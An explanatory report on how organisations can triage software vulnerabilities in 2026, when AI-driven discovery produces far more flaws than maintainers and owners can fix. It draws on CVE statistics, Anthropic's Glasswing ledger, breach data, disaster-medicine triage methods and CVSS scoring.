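# Triage under scarcity: deciding what to protect first when AI finds more software vulnerabilities than anyone can fix

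## Why fixes have become scarcer than known flaws

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not permit, such as reading private files or taking control of a machine. Large programs contain many flaws, most of them unnoticed. When somebody finds one, the producer can write a correction, called a patch, and the people who run the software can install it. Remediation means that the owner removes the risk altogether, by patching the affected system, replacing it or taking it out of service.

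No organisation can fix every flaw on the day it learns of it. Its remediation capacity, the number of fixes it can test and install in a given time, is limited, so hospitals, ministries, power companies and software firms have always dealt with some flaws first and left others for later. In 2026 these decisions became a matter of public policy, as AI systems began to find flaws in very large numbers while repairs still ran largely at the pace of human staff. States and firms now have to choose which systems to protect first and which to knowingly leave exposed for a while.

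### From discovery to repair

Anthropic described a 2026 case in which its AI model Claude Mythos Preview built an exploit for a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used inside other programs. An exploit is working code, or a set of steps, that turns a vulnerability into an attack. This one would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and so set up a fake bank site that looked genuine to customers.

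A finding is only a candidate until someone reproduces it and establishes that an attacker could use it. The finder then reports it privately to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the code, and keeps the details secret for an agreed period so that a patch can exist before criminals learn of the flaw. This custom is called coordinated disclosure, and Anthropic's limit has been 90 days. Within that time the maintainer confirms the flaw, writes a fix, checks that it breaks nothing else and releases a new version.

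At about the same point, an authorised body, often the vendor itself, usually assigns the flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier that lets scanners, bulletins and repair lists refer to the same defect. Maintainers sometimes ship a fix and publish nothing, so a count of CVEs is only a rough count of flaws.

None of this has yet made any affected system safer. Firms that built the library into their products must adopt the new version and ship their own update. Whoever runs the finished product must then work out which machines contain the flaw, test the update, choose when to install it, and very often restart the machines afterwards. If a vendor runs the software on its own servers, it does all of this itself. Otherwise, thousands of organisations must each do the work with their own staff.

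Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new, work out what the patch corrects, and target those who have not yet installed it. Sometimes the details become public before the patch does, as Krebs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* about a flaw in Microsoft's .NET Framework that was fixed in October. Security staff call a flaw "exploited" once attackers have used it against real targets, and a "zero-day" if they did so before the vendor had released a fix.

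### The supply of known flaws

By mid-November 2026, the year's CVE total was more than twice that of 2025. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries on 13 November, and the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. CVE.ICU counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also reported a measurable change in the pace of discovery.

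Some of the rise comes from changes in record-keeping. In mid-2026 FIRST, an international association of security response teams, published a forecast that separates several causes. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, VulnCheck and the code-hosting site GitHub had both expanded their cataloguing and entered old records, the amount of software in the world had grown, and many open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and reuse) were getting their first serious security check. It is unclear how much of the total each cause explains. FIRST had just raised its estimate for the year to about 66,000, which was 46 per cent above its original forecast according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), but by November the count was already far higher.

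Microsoft's patches provide a second measure, which a change in cataloguing can't inflate in the same way. On 13 October the company released fixes for 1,413 flaws, according to *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026). September's batch of nearly 1,000 had also been a record, at about ten times the usual monthly load, according to Krebs. In all of 2020, its previous record year, Microsoft patched 1,261. The company attributes the volume to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

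At the start of May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that skilled people with AI tools could now find and exploit old weaknesses on a large scale. The warning came in a blog post by its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, which The Record covered in *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. He called these weaknesses technical debt, meaning the defects that pile up when producers put speed and new features ahead of sound engineering. In passages quoted by Computer Weekly, the NCSC expected a "forced correction" of that debt across open-source, commercial and online software. It asked organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates to install across everything they run. The Microsoft batches of September and October fit that description well.

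### What it means for every system to become vulnerable at once

AI discovery changes how many people know about a software flaw and how soon the next person will find it. People sometimes say that it makes every system vulnerable at once, but taken literally this is wrong, because the flaws were already there. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Signals Potential AI-Driven Shift in Cybersecurity* reports that some of the flaws Mythos Preview found were decades old and had survived extensive human review.

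Very different organisations run the same few hundred components underneath their own software, and AI models have been searching those components for flaws. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) lists findings in the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL, the web server nginx and the database PostgreSQL. A serious defect in OpenSSL affects a bank, a hospital and a maker of network equipment in the same week. When many such defects surface within a few months, owners everywhere face long lists of defects to fix at the same time, and they all want help from the same vendors and specialists.

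VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of flaws, and they do not exploit them all at once. The repair work does arrive all at once, but the danger is spread very unevenly across the flaws, so defenders can reduce risk more by choosing which to fix first.

### Maintainers' time

Protecting a system from a known flaw takes three scarce resources: maintainers' time to write a fix, owners' time to install it, and permitted downtime, the hours when an owner may switch the system off. Owners can't install a patch that nobody has written, and a tested patch doesn't protect a machine that has to keep running and can't be stopped to install it. Over any long period, systems therefore become safe no faster than the most limited of the three resources allows, and adding capacity elsewhere only changes where the backlog forms.

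The best public view of the maintainers' queue comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026 to give software companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model for finding flaws. Anthropic reports some of the open-source findings to maintainers itself and lists them in a public ledger. Each entry begins as a digital fingerprint of the finding, so outsiders can later check the published details against it. The counts below are from Anthropic's dashboard as of 2 November 2026.

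| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 |
| Fix released by the maintainer | 629 |

This table shows two queues. The upper one forms before maintainers hear of a flaw, because six outside firms have to reproduce each candidate by hand. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step and acknowledges that it holds confirmed flaws it has lacked the capacity to report. The lower one forms in 680 open-source projects, where maintainers have answered most of the reports but released fixes for about one in eight.

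VulnCheck's analysis is harsher. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the firm's researcher Patrick Garrity removed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals from the ledger's 7,349 entries. Of the remaining 5,276, the ledger marked 217 as fixed. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without a recorded fix, and Anthropic had not yet sent the other 193. That is about one fix for every 23 reports sent to maintainers.

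Garrity counted 217 fixes and Anthropic counted 629 because they define a fix differently. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found that Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which the maintainer has since released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied, while Garrity counts only entries with the status "fixed". The definition also affects the trend considerably. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity emphasized that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September. But Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) had also recorded Anthropic's own September figure of 421, so by Anthropic's measure the gain was 208. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells AI models and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

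Even by the more favorable figure, the queue is growing fast. Reports in the ledger rose from about 2,300 to about 5,100 between Garrity's two readings, or roughly 13 new reports for each new fix. This ratio probably overstates the problem somewhat, because many of those reports were only weeks old in November and patches take a long time to create.

One reason maintainers can't simply go faster is that a report takes time even when it turns out to be worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 with published results, curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity, and nine were still awaiting a verdict. The dashboard gives a much higher rate of true findings, 94.2 per cent, but that rate covers only what the outside firms reviewed, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of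 its 5,087 reports directly, without that check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company has also had to lower some of its totals because many findings already reported turned out to duplicate others of its own.

Maintainers have begun to ration their attention. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, giving up secrecy for these to keep time for serious ones. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* lists curl and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty among the reporting programmes that backlogs forced to close.

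A small counterexample suggests that careful checking helps. KIberblick's own AI-assisted search has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and KIberblick says that maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. Each finding goes through a second check and comes with reproducible proof before a maintainer sees it. The projects received eight reports each on average, close to Anthropic's seven and a half, so the volume from one sender doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. The comparison is loose, though, because the scheme is tiny, its operators did the counting, and its projects may be easier to repair than a kernel or an encryption library.

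AI can also write patches, which may ease the shortage of maintainers' time more than any other shortage. Anthropic includes a proposed patch or a mitigation in its reports where it can. A mitigation, such as a firewall rule, blocks or limits an attack while the flaw remains. Microsoft's October release shows that a rich vendor with full control of its code can now produce fixes at a rate few people would have expected two years ago. For volunteers, deciding whether a report is true and whether a proposed change is safe is harder than writing the patch, and they are responsible for the result.

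Meanwhile, maintainers are getting less time to fix flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company will publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and others after 45, instead of after 90. Anthropic reasons that 90 days made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months, but that a bug one model can find is now increasingly likely to turn up in another model's search. There is some evidence for this in the ledger, where Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Under the shorter deadlines, some flaws will become public before a patch is available, leaving owners of the affected software with only mitigations. Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure on maintainers and promises to agree on a sustainable pace before sending any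 project a large batch of flaws.

### Owners' time

When Microsoft writes 1,413 fixes, its customers still have to install them. Corporate security teams often have to test updates before installing them across a network, as Krebs noted, in case a fix breaks other software. This work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of flaws, because Microsoft combines many Windows fixes into one monthly update that an owner installs once. But an update that changes more code can fail in more ways, and owners depend on many vendors who don't coordinate their releases.

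The 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report from the US telecoms company Verizon examines flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which is kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Attackers have already used these flaws, so owners have good reason to fix them quickly. Yet organisations fully remediated only 26 per cent of them in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, as CyberScoop reported. The median time to a full patch rose from 32 days to 43. Since only about a quarter of the flaws were fully patched, the median presumably covers only completed repairs and would be longer if it included unfinished ones.

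The figures cover more than 13,000 organisations. Much of the evidence comes from firms that scan their customers' systems for flaws. One of them, Qualys, contributed over a billion anonymised records spanning four editions of the report (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). A sample like this leans towards organisations that already pay somebody to look for their flaws. A small water utility with no scanner and one part-time technician is unlikely to appear in it, and there is little reason to think that such places patch faster.

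Verizon's numbers describe 2025, before Glasswing and the Microsoft records. Owners were falling behind when the annual CVE total was still about 48,000, and the median organisation already faced roughly 50 per cent more KEV flaws than in the year before. AI discovery therefore added to an existing shortage of installers' time. The delay had consequences. In the same report, exploitation of vulnerabilities became the most common way into victims' systems, accounting for 31 per cent of breaches, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*.

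FIRST's *Vulnerability Forecast Update* offers a more hopeful view. FIRST told maintainers to prepare for twice the work but expected the patching of live systems to stay steady, at least through the end of 2026. It argued that owners need to act fast only on flaws that attackers use or soon will, and that this group had not grown with the total. FIRST badly underestimated the total, but that does not refute its argument about urgent flaws. The argument does depend on owners being able to tell urgent flaws from the rest, and on attackers continuing to ignore most of what others discover. The Verizon data still give some cause for doubt, because they cover the urgent flaws, and performance on those got worse.

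### Permitted downtime

An owner may have the patch, the staff and a successful test and still be unable to install the patch, because a hospital's patient records, a payment system or a power station's controllers can stop only at certain hours, and some of them only during a planned shutdown once or twice a year. Hiring does not help with this, and a faster patch usually does not either. If a plant stops every twelve months, a fix that arrives a week after one shutdown is installed on the same day as a fix that arrives ten months after it.

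A shortage of downtime is harder to measure than the other shortages, because a figure such as Verizon's 43 days combines the time staff spent testing an update with the time the finished update spent waiting for a slot. Anthropic acknowledges the problem most clearly, in an exception to its disclosure policy. It has cut its disclosure period to 30 or 45 days, but accepts that flaws in software that is hard to deploy, such as that used in critical infrastructure, can't always be resolved in that time, and promises to agree on a timetable with the vendor case by case. A private timetable only holds while nobody else finds the same flaw, and Anthropic says others are increasingly likely to find it.

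## Setting the aim: what emergency medicine teaches about triage

Triage means sorting cases by a rule fixed in advance when there are too many to treat in time. Armies developed it for battle casualties, and ambulance services later adopted it for train crashes, bombings and earthquakes. *Mass Casualty Triage* (Lerner, Schwartz et al., 2008) describes how the aim changes in such events. An ambulance crew normally does everything it can for each patient, but after a disaster it tries to get the best outcome for the greatest number, even if some patients receive less care than they otherwise would.

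Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, says a disaster begins when the number or severity of injuries exceeds what local medical services can handle. A busy weekend night strains a city trauma centre, but its staff can still treat everyone fully. By the same test, the organisations in Verizon's data were beyond their capacity in 2025, when they fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws in the KEV catalogue.

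### Sorting the wounded

The most popular sorting method is START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, which a Californian fire department and a nearby hospital introduced in 1983. According to Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, a responder needs less than 60 seconds per patient. The steps run in this order:

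1. Tag everyone who can walk green, for minor injuries.
2. Check whether each remaining casualty is breathing. If not, reposition the head once to open the airway. If the person still does not breathe, tag them black, for dead.
3. Count the breaths. Anyone taking more than 30 a minute gets a red tag, for immediate treatment.
4. Press a fingertip and watch how quickly the colour returns, which gives a rough measure of circulation. If it returns slowly, tag the person red. (In a modified version, the responder feels for a pulse at the wrist.)
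5. Give a simple command. Anyone who can't follow it gets a red tag.
6. Tag everyone else yellow, for treatment that can wait.

The responder makes no diagnosis and doesn't ask who the patient is. This makes START fast but crude, since a person with a serious internal injury may still be able to walk. Lerner and her colleagues tried to correct such weaknesses. Their committee examined nine existing systems, found that nobody had properly validated any of them, and combined what it considered the best parts into SALT (sort, assess, life-saving interventions, and treatment or transport).

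Responders using SALT first ask everyone who can walk to go to a particular place, then ask those who remain to wave. They then examine everyone one by one, starting with people who did neither and anyone with obvious heavy bleeding, followed by those who waved and finally the walkers. Before choosing a tag, the responder gives any quick treatment that could save the patient's life, such as stopping a major bleed, opening the airway or injecting an antidote. SALT uses the same tags as START, plus a grey one called "expectant".

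Lerner and colleagues define the expectant (grey-tag) category as patients who are unlikely to survive given the help available at the scene, so it isn't limited to those who would die whatever anyone did. A badly burned patient may get a red tag when there are sixteen ambulances but a grey one when there are four. Frykberg says more bluntly that some patients whom doctors might have saved will go untreated as a result. The SALT committee added safeguards. Responders must be able to find grey-tagged patients again easily, and they reassess them as help arrives. A first responder who is unsure can tag a patient red until someone more experienced comes.

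### Counting the errors

Overtriage means giving urgent treatment to cases that did not need it, and undertriage means failing to give it to cases that did. Following the definitions in Frykberg and Tepas (1988), in *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut*, the two rates are:

overtriage = non-critical casualties sent for urgent care ÷ all casualties sent for urgent care

undertriage = critical casualties not sent for urgent care ÷ all casualties not sent for urgent care

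Suppose that a bomb injures 100 people, of whom 20 are in critical condition, and that responders tag 30 people red.

| | Critical | Not critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged red | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Not tagged red | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Overtriage is 14 ÷ 30, or 47 per cent. Undertriage is 4 ÷ 70, or about 6 per cent. If the responders had been more cautious and tagged 45 people red, they might have caught 19 of the 20 critical patients. Undertriage would then fall to 1 ÷ 55, or about 2 per cent, and overtriage would rise to 26 ÷ 45, or 58 per cent. Three more critical patients would reach a surgeon quickly, but twelve more people who could have waited would be in the same queue. Frykberg writes that trauma centres generally accept about 50 per cent overtriage to bring dangerous undertriage down to zero.

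Published rates should be read carefully because researchers divide by different totals. Some divide by everyone at the scene, which gives 14 per cent overtriage and 4 per cent undertriage with 30 red tags. But the responders missed 4 of the 20 critical patients, or 20 per cent.

### How accurate the sorting is

The most detailed test of START in a real disaster comes from Orange County, California, where the method originated. In April 2002 a freight train collided there with a commuter train carrying 262 people, and paramedics sorted the victims with START. In *Does START triage work?*, Kahn, Schultz and Miller (2009) compared the tags of 148 patients with their hospital records, using criteria set beforehand for each colour. Paramedics had tagged 66 patients correctly (44.6 per cent), overtriaged 79 and undertriaged three. Only two of the 22 people with red tags had immediately life-threatening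 injuries, so overtriage among the red tags was 91 per cent by the formula above.

The tags still helped the most seriously hurt. Both critical patients had red tags, and the red-tagged group reached hospital about an hour before the others. But two patients are far too few to show that START reliably catches critical cases. The researchers also couldn't always separate the method's errors from the paramedics'. Six people with yellow tags had been walking at the scene, according to their records, and should have been tagged green.

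Franc, Kirkland and colleagues (2021), in *METASTART*, combined results from many studies, most of them exercises with simulated patients. They estimated that users of START choose the right category 73 per cent of the time, with 14 per cent overtriage and 10 per cent undertriage. Accuracy in the individual studies ranged from 27 to 99 per cent, so the average is a poor guide to any one incident. They concluded that START was not accurate enough to be a reliable disaster tool. Wisnesky and colleagues describe an analysis of 208 victims of the 2005 London bombings in which three triage systems each gave top priority to only half of the critically injured and to no one else. The errors in London were therefore undertriage, whereas those in Orange County were nearly all overtriage.

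Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a correct triage decision. *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage* (Tiyawat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied SALT to the records of 3,097 trauma patients in Milwaukee and checked the resulting tags against several standards. The same tags identified 1.3 per cent of the patients who belonged in the "delayed" group by one standard and 72.2 per cent by another. Anyone who adopts a ranking for software flaws will face the same difficulty, and would do well to follow Kahn and colleagues in defining a correct ranking in writing before looking at the outcomes.

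### Overtriage and deaths in bombings

The strongest claim about overtriage is that it kills people. Frykberg compiled data on ten bombings, or groups of bombings, from 1969 to 1995, which had 1,880 survivors, 294 of them critically injured. For each, he compared the overtriage rate with the critical mortality rate, the share of critically injured survivors who later died. After the Guildford pub bombings, overtriage was 8 per cent and none of the 22 critical patients died. After the 1983 attack on the US Marine barracks in Beirut, it was 80 per cent and seven of 19 died. Across the ten, the correlation between the two rates was 0.92, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line. Frykberg attributes this to lightly injured people crowding the hospital, so that staff take longer to find the few who need surgery at once.

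There are good reasons to be cautious about this correlation. It rests on ten points and 37 deaths. At the Old Bailey in London, only four survivors were critical and one of them died; had that patient lived, the point would have moved from 25 per cent to zero. The bombings also differed in ways that affect survival, such as the force of the explosion and whether a building collapsed. Frykberg also points out that Beirut and the American base at Cu Chi in Vietnam were isolated, so everybody had to travel a long way for treatment, which both raised overtriage and delayed surgery. This last objection is weaker than it looks, because recalculating the correlation from Frykberg's table without those two sites still gives about 0.90.

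The earlier analysis by Frykberg and Tepas began from 220 incidents and found a relationship of almost the same strength, but it offers little independent support because the two papers draw on many of the same bombings. Frykberg also reports a hospital computer simulation by Asher Hirshberg and colleagues, in which cutting overtriage from 50 to 25 per cent did not improve outcomes. Hirshberg nevertheless joined Frykberg in signing the editorial *Is overtriage associated with increased mortality? The evidence says "yes"* (Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues, 2008).

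Overtriage probably does harm when urgent and non-urgent cases compete for the same few people, and does much less when there is capacity to spare. Software owners face this competition because the same staff test every update. Urgent cases are also rarer among software flaws than among the survivors in Frykberg's table, 16 per cent of whom were critical. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of flaws, so an owner who treated every flaw as urgent would have an overtriage rate of more than 98 per cent.

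### Whose claim comes first

START and SALT both aim to save the most lives, but that is only one view of how to allocate scarce treatment. In an ordinary emergency department, staff generally see the sickest patient first. The argument for doing the same in a disaster is that the person who stands to lose most has the strongest claim to treatment, however many other patients there are. The objection is that one very sick patient can use up resources that would have saved several others, which the expectant category exists to prevent.

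Others would give everyone an equal chance, for instance by drawing lots. They argue that each person's life matters as much to them as other people's lives matter to those people, and that patients with good prospects have often had better health and more money to begin with. But a lottery can save fewer people. Suppose a team can save either one patient who needs all its time or five who each need a fifth of it. Tossing a coin would save three people on average, while always choosing the five would save five. People who still prefer the coin deny that separate people's claims add up to a bigger one, and medical data can't settle that question. Many who reject the coin in this case would still accept a lottery between patients with equal prospects.

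Even people who agree on counting may count different things. *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care* compares rules for allocating ventilators. New York's guidelines use an organ failure score, with the aim of getting the most patients out of hospital alive. Colorado's also adjust for other illnesses, because the aim there is to save the most years of life. Software owners face the same kind of choice when they estimate losses. If only money counts, a payments company outranks a small clinic, which matters a great deal when the state decides whom to help.

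Whatever aim hospitals choose, many medical ethicists want them to choose it before a crisis. Crisis standards of care are published plans for moving from normal treatment to the best that staff can manage in a catastrophe. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, applies the idea to cyberattacks that disrupt radiology and radiation treatment. It describes an intermediate stage, in which staff use workarounds but expect the same results for patients, and then a crisis stage, in which care changes substantially.

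A published plan spares tired doctors from inventing rules at the bedside and lets the people affected object while there is still time to change it. In *How to Best Protect People With Diabetes From the Impact of SARS-CoV-2*, James Tabery describes how US states revised their triage protocols in the spring and summer of 2020 after critics raised concerns about discrimination by age and disability, though he thinks some protocols still put people with certain conditions at a disadvantage. *Process of Development of a County-wide Crisis Care Plan* describes how officials in Riverside County, California, set an ethical framework before any emergency. They reasoned that patients who could not get life-saving equipment should still receive comfort care and not be abandoned, and that this would be acceptable only if the process was open.

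Many plans fall short of this. In *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic*, Romney, Fox and colleagues (2020) found 31 such plans among US states. Eighteen had a strong ethical basis, and only 16 stated clearly what would trigger the plan and who was responsible. Without a trigger, staff are left to argue during an emergency about whether it has begun. Software owners have the same gap if their patching policy covers normal months but has no rule for a month like October 2026.

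### Freeing capacity

Hospitals can also make room through reverse triage, in which staff send home the current patients who run the least risk from leaving early. *Evacuation from Healthcare Facilities in Poland* credits the idea to Gabor Kelen and Frederick Burkle, who wanted existing patients and disaster victims to have equal consideration for the same beds. The number of beds freed depends heavily on the criteria for early discharge. *Primary Health Care and Disasters* reports that Kelen's team judged 40, 47 and 59 per cent of patients fit for early discharge in three American hospitals, while other researchers, using other criteria elsewhere, found about 20 per cent and in one case 6 per cent.

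Software owners can similarly stop doing the maintenance that protects least. An IT department can postpone new features, retire programs that hardly anyone uses, and let low-risk updates install automatically without a full test. Maintainers can also cut back, as curl's team did when it stopped handling minor flaws in private. As with early discharge, some of these decisions will go wrong, so it makes sense to start with systems whose failure would be only a nuisance and that staff can fix quickly.

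### A ranking rule for systems

Carried over to computers, the aim of disaster medicine is to prevent as much harm as possible with the effort available. That gives a simple rule for ordering the work:

priority = (probability of attack × loss × share of risk removed) ÷ effort

The probability covers a fixed period, such as the next 30 days. The loss should include harm to patients or customers as well as the owner's costs. The share of risk removed is close to 100 per cent for a good patch and lower for a mitigation that leaves some attack routes open. The unit of effort should be whatever is scarcest, which may be staff hours, maintainers' time or permitted downtime.

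Here is the calculation for an invented hospital with four vulnerable systems, where staff hours are the scarce resource.

| System and measure | Probability of attack in 30 days | Loss | Share of risk removed | Hours | Harm averted | Harm averted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access gateway, patch | 20% | $2,000,000 | 90% | 12 | $360,000 | $30,000 |
| Staff laptops, automatic update | 10% | $300,000 | 95% | 3 | $28,500 | $9,500 |
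| Scanner controller, firewall rule | 5% | $1,000,000 | 60% | 5 | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| Patient-records server, patch | 3% | $8,000,000 | 80% | 40 | $192,000 | $4,800 |

If the team has 40 hours this week and starts with its most valuable system, it spends the whole week on the records server and averts $192,000 of expected harm. If it follows the rule, it finishes the other three jobs in 20 hours, averts $418,500, and has half the week left to start on the server. Until that job is finished, the server's flaw is deferred. A deferral is a deliberate, recorded decision to leave a flaw unfixed until a later date or event, which the US federal patching rule of June 2026 also allows.

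Even if the hospital accepts the rule's aim, following the ranking strictly can waste time, because each job has to be finished to count. With 52 hours and no way to carry unfinished work over, the hospital would do best to patch the gateway and the records server, which averts $552,000. Taking the jobs in order would leave 32 hours idle, because the server needs 40. The ranking also depends on rough estimates. If the chance of an attack on the records server were just under 6 per cent instead of 3, that job would move ahead of the laptops into second place, and few hospitals could tell those two probabilities apart. The rule is better at putting the gateway first than at ordering the other three jobs.

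### Where computers differ from patients

Unlike injuries, attackers can respond to triage decisions. If they learn that the hospital always fixes internal servers last, they have a reason to target those servers. The 3 per cent in the table then rises to 6 or 10, and the hospital has made its ranking wrong by following it. This complicates the case for publishing rules in advance. A reasonable compromise is to publish the criteria and the longest permitted wait, so that customers and regulators can object, but keep the list of deferred systems secret. Owners can also choose some low-ranked flaws at random to fix each month. Medical ethicists defend lotteries as fair, and here a lottery also keeps attackers from relying on any particular flaw staying open.

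Unlike a crash injury, a compromise can also spread, because an intruder on one machine can use it to reach others. Suppose an attacker who breaks into the hospital's laptops has a 15 per cent chance of getting from there to the patient records. That adds 10% × 15% × $8,000,000, or $120,000, to the expected loss from the laptops. The update would remove 95 per cent of it, so the harm averted rises from $28,500 to $142,500, or $47,500 an hour, and the laptops move ahead of the gateway. Infectious disease is a closer comparison than a train crash, and Lerner and colleagues warn that SALT would not work in a large biological incident, where patients appear at different times in many places. Software flaws arrive in much the same way, and fixing one system changes the risk to others, so an owner has to recalculate the ranking regularly.

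An hour of a maintainer's work can help thousands of owners, while an hour of a surgeon's work helps one patient. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a library, a flaw in it causes an expected loss of $500 for each of them, and the maintainer needs 20 hours to fix it. If everyone installs the fix, it averts $5 million in losses, or $250,000 per hour of the maintainer's time. If only 26 per cent do, as with the KEV flaws in Verizon's data, the figure falls to $65,000 per hour. That is still more than twice the value of an hour spent on the hospital's gateway, which is a strong argument for helping upstream maintainers. However, owners who don't install the fix may end up worse off once attackers have studied the patch.

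Finally, an owner can switch a system off and bring it back later, which a doctor can't do with a patient. The hospital could shut its remote-access gateway for two days while it waits for a patch, though staff couldn't work remotely during that time. Good backups also help by reducing the loss from an attack. If the hospital could restore its records server within hours, and this cut the loss from $8 million to $2 million, patching the server would avert only $1,200 an hour and could safely wait longer. Backups can't make stolen patient records private again or repair a machine that an attacker has physically damaged, so the hospital should estimate those losses separately and count them in full.

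## Ranking flaws by severity, likelihood and known exploitation

The ranking rule requires a probability of attack and a loss for every flaw. An owner with thousands of open flaws can't estimate both by hand, but three free public sources help. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage that would do. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. The KEV catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. None of them measures what a particular machine is worth to its owner, so the owner still has to estimate the loss.

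### How a CVSS score comes about

FIRST publishes CVSS as an open standard. Version 3.1 is still the most widely used, although version 4 is out. To score a flaw, an analyst answers eight questions, known as the base metrics. Four cover whether the attack works over a network, needs unusual conditions, requires the attacker to have an account, and requires another user to do something, such as open a file. Three cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each rated none, low or high. The last, called scope, covers whether the damage can spread beyond the component that contains the flaw.

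Each answer has a fixed numerical weight. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the arithmetic, which for a flaw whose damage stays within its own component is:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

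base score = exploitability + impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

For example, a flaw might let anyone on the internet take complete control of a program without an account or a user's help. Its four attack weights are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, so exploitability is 3.89. Each "high" damage rating has a weight of 0.56, so impact is 5.87. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to a score of 9.8. If the attacker needs an ordinary account, the score drops to 8.8. If the attacker needs no account but can only crash the program, it is 7.5.

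Most scores cluster near the top because published flaws resemble each other in the ways CVSS measures. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) examined 49,599 flaws scored under an older version of the system. Attackers could reach 87 per cent of them over a network, and 95 per cent required no login, so the exploitability half of the score hardly varied. A flaw rated "high" on all three kinds of damage then gets almost six points from those ratings alone. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) found that in December 2022, 58 per cent of published CVEs scored 7 or more, the range that the standard labels high or critical.

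Analysts also disagree about the answers. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional CVSS users who gave the same flaws different ratings, and sometimes contradicted their own earlier ones. A bigger limitation is that the base score leaves out attackers' behaviour. The standard has optional metrics for whether an exploit exists and how important the affected system is, but public databases distribute only the base score, so owners who want the rest have to work it out themselves.

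### Who assigns the scores now

For years most owners got their CVSS scores from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's analysts tried to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE, a step they call enrichment. The product list matters as much as the score because it lets an owner match a flaw to the machines that contain it.

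NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE on 15 April 2026. Submissions had risen 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and a backlog had been growing since early 2024. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that day (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

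According to SecurityWeek, NIST now gives priority to three groups of flaws: those in the KEV catalogue, which NIST aims to process within a day; those in software that federal agencies use; and those in software that a 2021 presidential order on cybersecurity defines as critical. NIST still lists every other CVE in its database but labels it lowest priority. It has treated most of the old backlog the same way, though anyone may email to ask NIST to enrich a particular flaw. If NIST repeated its 2025 output this year, it would enrich about two in five of the CVEs that had appeared by mid-November.

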